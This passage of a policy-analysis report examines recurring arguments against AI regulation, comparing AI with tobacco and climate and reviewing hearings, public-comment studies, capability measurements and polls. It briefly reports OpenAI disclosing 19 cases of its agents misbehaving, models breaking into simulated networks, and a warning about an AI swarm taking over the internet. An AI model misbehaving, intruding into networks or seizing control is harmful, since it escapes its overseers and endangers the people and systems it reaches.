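Amodei uses the argument too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons match other arguments among the fourteen: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great and it is possible to build AI safely. Since he also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, a campaigner for a pause could fairly ask him when a pause would have been right. He answers that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. But that leaves the decision to the company, and he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

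### When "too late" is an excuse

People can draw opposite conclusions from the claim that time has run out or is about to. Someone who says dangerous models have already spread may conclude that rules are pointless, while Barnett concludes that governments should hurry because such models might spread.

The claim is an excuse when what the speaker says is lost has no bearing on the proposed measure. Analysts in Global Times said that attempts to erect barriers could not stop China's open models. That is a reasonable objection to export controls, but it would be an excuse if somebody used it against shared safety tests, which don't require China to stop anything.

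A warning is a forecast when the speaker says what will become impossible, and by when. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet is a forecast that people can check between March and September 2027. If no AI system is close to that ability by the end of that period, he should say that he was wrong about the speed. Barnett gives no date. He argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict a model's abilities before a company trains it, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. This is honest, but it means that he could repeat the warning every year and nobody could refute it.

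Whether Barnett's uncertainty justifies haste depends on the cost of preparing. In the worked example about waiting, there was a 10% chance of a harm of 1,000, and a law costing 10 would prevent it. Suppose the evidence will certainly arrive, but there is a probability w that governments will have lost the power to act by then. Preparations that keep this power are worth

0.1 × w × (1,000 − 10) = 99w,

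because they matter only if the danger is real and the window would otherwise have closed. If they cost 1, they are worth making when w is above about 1%. If they cost 10, w has to be above about 10%.

Barnett says that his measures would cost relatively little but doesn't estimate how much. Mandatory reporting of dangerous capabilities is cheap. Other measures may not be, such as putting location trackers that nobody can switch off in every new AI chip, or limiting chip sales to small buyers, who would have to rent computing from large companies instead. The calculation supports the cheap measures even for someone who doubts that the window is closing, but that person can reasonably ask Barnett for better evidence for the expensive ones.

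### What followed

Voluntary promises came soon after both warnings. The first companies made their commitments at the White House about seven weeks after the 2023 statement. On 29 September 2026, 17 days after the second warning, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Johnson had been planning such a meeting since 13 September, so the essay probably helped bring it about, although that month's safety failures would have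 put pressure on the White House anyway.

Companies have gone furthest with the first of Amodei's three steps. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but no federal law requires companies to have them. On the second, companies have not agreed on a common limit to the speed of progress. On the third, Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

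In November Amodei moved from asking for coordination to outlining a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. The proposal gives opponents a more specific measure to argue about than either warning did.

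## Which arguments recur and how they change as AI improves

In 2024 the opponents of SB 1047 mostly asked for more evidence. When Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI down two years later, Donald Trump and Mike Johnson mostly talked about China. This may be because AI had improved in the meantime, so that "there is no evidence" gave way to "others will not stop" and "it cannot be stopped". The seven cases seem to fit this explanation, but larger collections of text fit it less well.

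### The five families in seven cases

In the table, "main" means opponents of a measure relied heavily on that family of arguments, "present" means somebody used it, and "absent" means it played no visible part.

| Case | Wait for evidence | Someone else first | Small steps suffice | Action costs too much | It cannot be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Main: "no proof", from 1954 into the 1990s | Present: smokers' own choice; state laws instead of town laws | Present: advertising codes; low-tar cigarettes | Main, in later years: lost jobs and tax revenue | Absent |
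| Climate | Main in the 1990s: unsettled science | Main: poorer countries' exemption from Kyoto | Present: future technology, such as electric planes | Main: lost jobs and household bills | Present: clean energy won't work |
| SB 1047 | Main: no reliable tests; marginal risk unknown | Present: leave it to Congress; regulate users | Absent: the bill's sponsor, not its opponents, cited company promises | Present: damage to open models; wait for a better bill | Present: models from other states would arrive anyway |
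| EU AI Act | Present: too early, because standards were late | Present: the US and China were moving ahead | Absent | Main: the cost of compliance | Absent |
| US state laws | Absent | Main: Congress should act instead; China would gain | Present: OpenAI's offer of voluntary cooperation | Present: the burden of fifty sets of rules | Absent |
| Voluntary commitments and the testing order | Absent | Present: Trump's worry about the lead over China | Main: testing without a law | Present: Anthropic's warning that the government's standard would halt releases | Absent |
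| The two warnings | Present: models were too weak to learn from in 2023 | Main: China | Present: companies can regulate themselves | Present: Congress has to get it right | Present: no company will really slow down |

Arguments about cost and arguments that somebody else should act first appear in all seven cases, probably because people can make them with little knowledge of the subject. Every rule costs something, and there is always another government that could act first. The claim that nothing can be done appears in three cases and is the main argument in none.

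These marks are judgements, and another reader might change several of them. Some of the cases are well known because they clearly illustrate one family, so the table can't show how common each family is in the wider debate.

### Hearings, public comments and interviews

Inevitability and rivalry with China were common themes before SB 1047 was introduced. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped the statements into themes, three of which industry witnesses often raised and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI protects American values. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", and NVIDIA's chief scientist told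 the senators two hearings later that the genie was already out.

Leach interprets the senators as repeating ideas supplied by industry, but in the genie example the senator spoke first. One person did the coding and chose the examples, and the paper doesn't count how often each theme came up. It gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Its list of names supports 21, which would make the ten industry representatives about half of the witnesses, not the overwhelming majority described in the abstract.

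The senators mostly used the inevitability argument against a pause, which is compatible with wanting strict rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, but he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced models that same year.

Companies often call for evidence-based policy, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check on how much evidence they supply themselves. It covers 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies, excluding comments shorter than two pages and near-identical campaign letters. A language model extracted the sources cited in the comments. In a test on hand-marked documents, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about 81% of what it extracted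 was correct.

Tran and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a comment of typical length will contain about four citations if it comes from a business, nearly seven if it comes from a trade association and more than nine if it comes from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues write that this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic.

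That claim goes further than their data. They didn't record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule, or whether the businesses that cited little were the ones asking for more proof. Somebody who thinks a rule lacks evidence also has less to cite than somebody defending it. Businesses may leave citing evidence to their trade associations. A count of citations also can't show whether AI companies share the test results that only they have.

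Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study of comments on US tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters on research that was not peer-reviewed or came from people with a conflict of interest. In comments on AI, Tran and colleagues found no similar divide between types of commenter. About 42% of the research papers cited had not yet been peer-reviewed, and no group differed reliably from the others after adjustment for comment length and repeat commenters.

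The 10,068 submissions to the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy published in July 2025, are a larger but messier collection. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the technology policy think tank IFP, 93% came from individuals, and nearly all of these concerned copyright. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organisations. About 13% of these recommendations (605) were about gathering evidence of AI's risks, for example through testing or incident reports. Frontier developers were more likely than other organisations to avoid that subject and to ask for deregulation.

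Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the same submissions into six worldviews, and read 45 of them closely. The technology companies, investors and trade associations disagreed about much, but most of those that discussed state laws wanted federal rules to override them. Six months after the veto of SB 1047, a16z was still making the argument from evidence, objecting in its submission to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". Anthropic also proposed an evidence threshold, but included a rule that would apply once it was met. It wrote that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

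The worldview counts are less useful than the close reading. The researchers told the language model to label any comment that stressed American leadership in a global race as "National Security Hawk", so the number of comments with that label partly reflects the instructions. Their "civil society" group also includes JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and all the trade associations, which blurs the contrast with industry.

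The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* examines the sources of disagreement about AI risk in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, broadcast between 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. Of the disagreements underlying the conflicting pairs, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts and 19% about present facts, although present facts made up 39% of the premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

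Someone who says "we don't know enough" may be asking for evidence about the future, which measurements of today's models can provide only indirectly. In a study of eight years of interviews on one podcast, a common reason for optimism was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Rapid progress counts against that claim. Another common reason was that AI has no dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved, and a model can become much more capable without settling that question. The study covers the podcast's guests, not legislators, and it pools all the interviews, so it doesn't show whether the arguments changed over time.

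### The capability record

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is an average of one doubling every 4.2 months, and METR puts the current rate at one every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the comparison with March 2025 is imperfect.

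The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Companies have also disclosed real incidents. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

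| Period | Capability | Prominent arguments for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, released in March | Senate hearings: a pause is impossible; the United States must keep its lead |
| 2024 | Chinese models still behind American ones | SB 1047: not enough evidence |
| Early 2025 | Time horizon of about an hour; China's DeepSeek R1 close to American models | Action Plan: one federal rule; competition with China |
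| April to June 2026 | First success on the UK institute's small network; most of OpenAI's disclosed incidents | Testing order: voluntary tests are enough |
| September to December 2026 | Time horizon of up to 27 hours; success on the institute's hardest network | Replies to Amodei: China; companies can regulate themselves; nobody will slow down |

The timing doesn't fit the idea that better AI displaced the argument from evidence. The clearest change came between the veto in September 2024 and the Action Plan submissions in March 2025, when models' time horizon was only about an hour. Models then improved greatly, but China was still the leading argument in September 2026.

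Better evidence has probably had a narrower effect. It is now hard to claim that nobody knows whether AI can carry out serious cyberattacks, and in 2026 even Johnson, who opposed a moratorium, accepted that AI needed independent auditors. The evidence for loss of control consists of mostly limited incidents and a forecast, so asking for more proof is still reasonable if the request comes with a way to get it. Trump, meanwhile, was still talking about "things that won't happen". In congressional speeches on climate, arguments for delay were added to denial but did not replace it, and the AI debate may follow the same pattern.

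### Other explanations for the change

The 2024 US election is the most obvious alternative explanation. Trump wanted fewer rules and cared about beating China, so companies had good reason to emphasise both. This fits the speed of the change and OpenAI's reversal on licensing. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the month Trump took office, so honest worry about China and a calculated appeal to the new government would have appeared at the same time.

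Money probably explains how heavily the arguments were promoted better than it explains which ones people chose. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Of the 17 policy experts interviewed for the paper, 15 said that industry influences policy by setting the agenda. But this growth came before the argument from evidence was most prominent, and the big pro-industry super PACs started only in August 2025. In 2024, a16z made its case about evidence while also paying for a website about China.

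Public attention to AI rose too late to have caused a change that took place in early 2025. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. This rise could explain why politicians in September 2026 preferred to say that rules must wait or must be done right, rather than deny that there was a problem.

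The proposed measures also changed, and this may matter more than any of the other causes. SB 1047 would have penalised developers for failing to foresee harm, so opponents could reply that nobody can foresee it yet. They can answer a state law by saying that Congress should act instead, and a slowdown by saying that rivals will carry on. If opponents choose arguments to fit each measure, the arguments will change whenever the proposals do, even if AI does not improve and nobody changes their mind.

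A study could separate these causes by following the same speakers over several years and recording which measure each statement was about. Researchers could, for example, identify which of the fourteen arguments appear in testimony and public comments from 2023 to 2027 in Washington, several US states, Brussels and London.

- If capability drives the change, speakers everywhere should drop the argument from evidence after major test results or incidents.
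- If the election does, the change should be sharpest in Washington and start in late 2024.
- If money does, it should appear first among politicians who receive it and groups that depend on it.
- If public attention does, elected officials should change more than lobbyists, soon after news coverage rises.
- If the measure does, the arguments should stay much the same when legislators reintroduce a similar bill.

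To detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of comments that use the argument from evidence, researchers would need about 290 comments from each period. This is feasible, since Tran and colleagues have already collected 709 from businesses alone, though researchers would need more after dividing the comments by measure and year. Labelling the comments reliably is harder, as Birhane and colleagues found.

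### Public opinion and what governments did

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 people in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 86% agreed, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. In Navigator Research's poll that month, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 64% of adults thought so in September, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

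Congress has still passed no law on frontier models. The Action Plan also left out much of what commenters had asked for. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations and found that it lacked guardrails for high-risk uses, which many commenters had wanted, including some who shared the administration's enthusiasm for innovation. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the submissions with those in the plan and concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns. That doesn't prove companies persuaded the government, because the president had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI before anybody submitted a comment.

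One reason for the gap is that people want regulation but don't make it a priority. Even after AI rose in Navigator Research's poll, 61% of respondents chose inflation and the cost of living, about three times as many as chose AI. A politician who delays an AI law therefore probably loses few votes, and it is unclear which party would gain them. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for the Democrats in September, but in Labow's poll that month 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

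The polls also cover regulation in general, whereas delay arguments are about particular measures. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they would trust most with the job, only 33% chose a new federal agency, and 48% chose independent experts. A legislator can therefore sincerely say that the public wants rules without knowing which ones.

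The public may not have the same risks in mind as experts. The AI company Imbue studied individuals' comments on an earlier federal request and found far more worry about jobs and copyright than about uncontrollable systems. In Navigator Research's 2026 poll, 44% of respondents chose safety and security as one of their top two concerns, more than chose any other option, but that category combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity.

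*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a poll of 1,928 British adults that tests the free-rider argument more directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that employs Parker and favours binding rules, ran the poll. Only 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries on AI was important even if it meant lighter rules, while 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. People tend to agree with statements put to them in polls, so both figures are probably too high, which makes the weak support for the free-rider argument more believable. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but had not proposed a bill by December 2025.

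### How AI compares with tobacco and climate change

The similarities are mostly in the arguments and tactics. Companies in all three fields offered voluntary measures when laws seemed likely. Groups that opposed regulation publicised high estimates of what it would cost, and some people called for more research without saying what result would satisfy them. Like tobacco companies, AI companies have also asked higher levels of government to override stricter local rules. The differences are mostly in the problem itself and in what outsiders can find out about it.

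| | Tobacco | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Strong by the mid-1960s | Very strong on the cause of warming | Divided on the likelihood of catastrophe |
| Speed | Disease usually appears decades after people start smoking | Warming builds up over decades | Capabilities change within months |
| Companies that ask for rules | Rare; the industry mostly held together | Some, such as likely winners from a carbon market | Several, including Anthropic and, in 2023, OpenAI |
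| Internal documents | A huge archive, released through lawsuits | Some, including Exxon's research | Few |
| National security | Hardly relevant | A secondary argument | Central, for companies and governments |

Experts disagree more about AI risk than they did about the harms of tobacco in 1970, so asking for more evidence before acting is more defensible for AI. It is still a weak argument against reporting rules.

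Rapid progress affects the arguments both for and against delay. At the current rate, the time horizon METR measures grows about tenfold in a year. A legislature that postpones an AI rule for a year therefore faces far more capable systems, whereas one that postponed a cigarette warning faced the same cigarettes. That is a reason to hurry. But a detailed rule passed today may be badly out of date next year, which is a reason to prefer reporting duties and regular reviews over fixed technical limits.

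It is harder to infer AI companies' motives from their interests than it was with tobacco companies, because some AI companies ask for regulation. It is more useful to look at what each company proposed and whether it kept supporting the proposal once legislators took it up.

Outsiders know very little about what AI companies say in private. There is no equivalent of the tobacco archive for AI, so an accusation that an AI company is knowingly using false arguments to gain time usually rests on the company's interests and public record. A court case or whistleblower protections such as those in SB 53 could change this. Any documents that emerge might also show that executives believed what they said.

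The argument that regulation would strengthen a foreign military has no real counterpart in the tobacco industry's case against health warnings. For AI it is sometimes plausible, but it also gives governments a reason for secrecy, which makes it harder to check. National security arguments don't always favour delay, as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.
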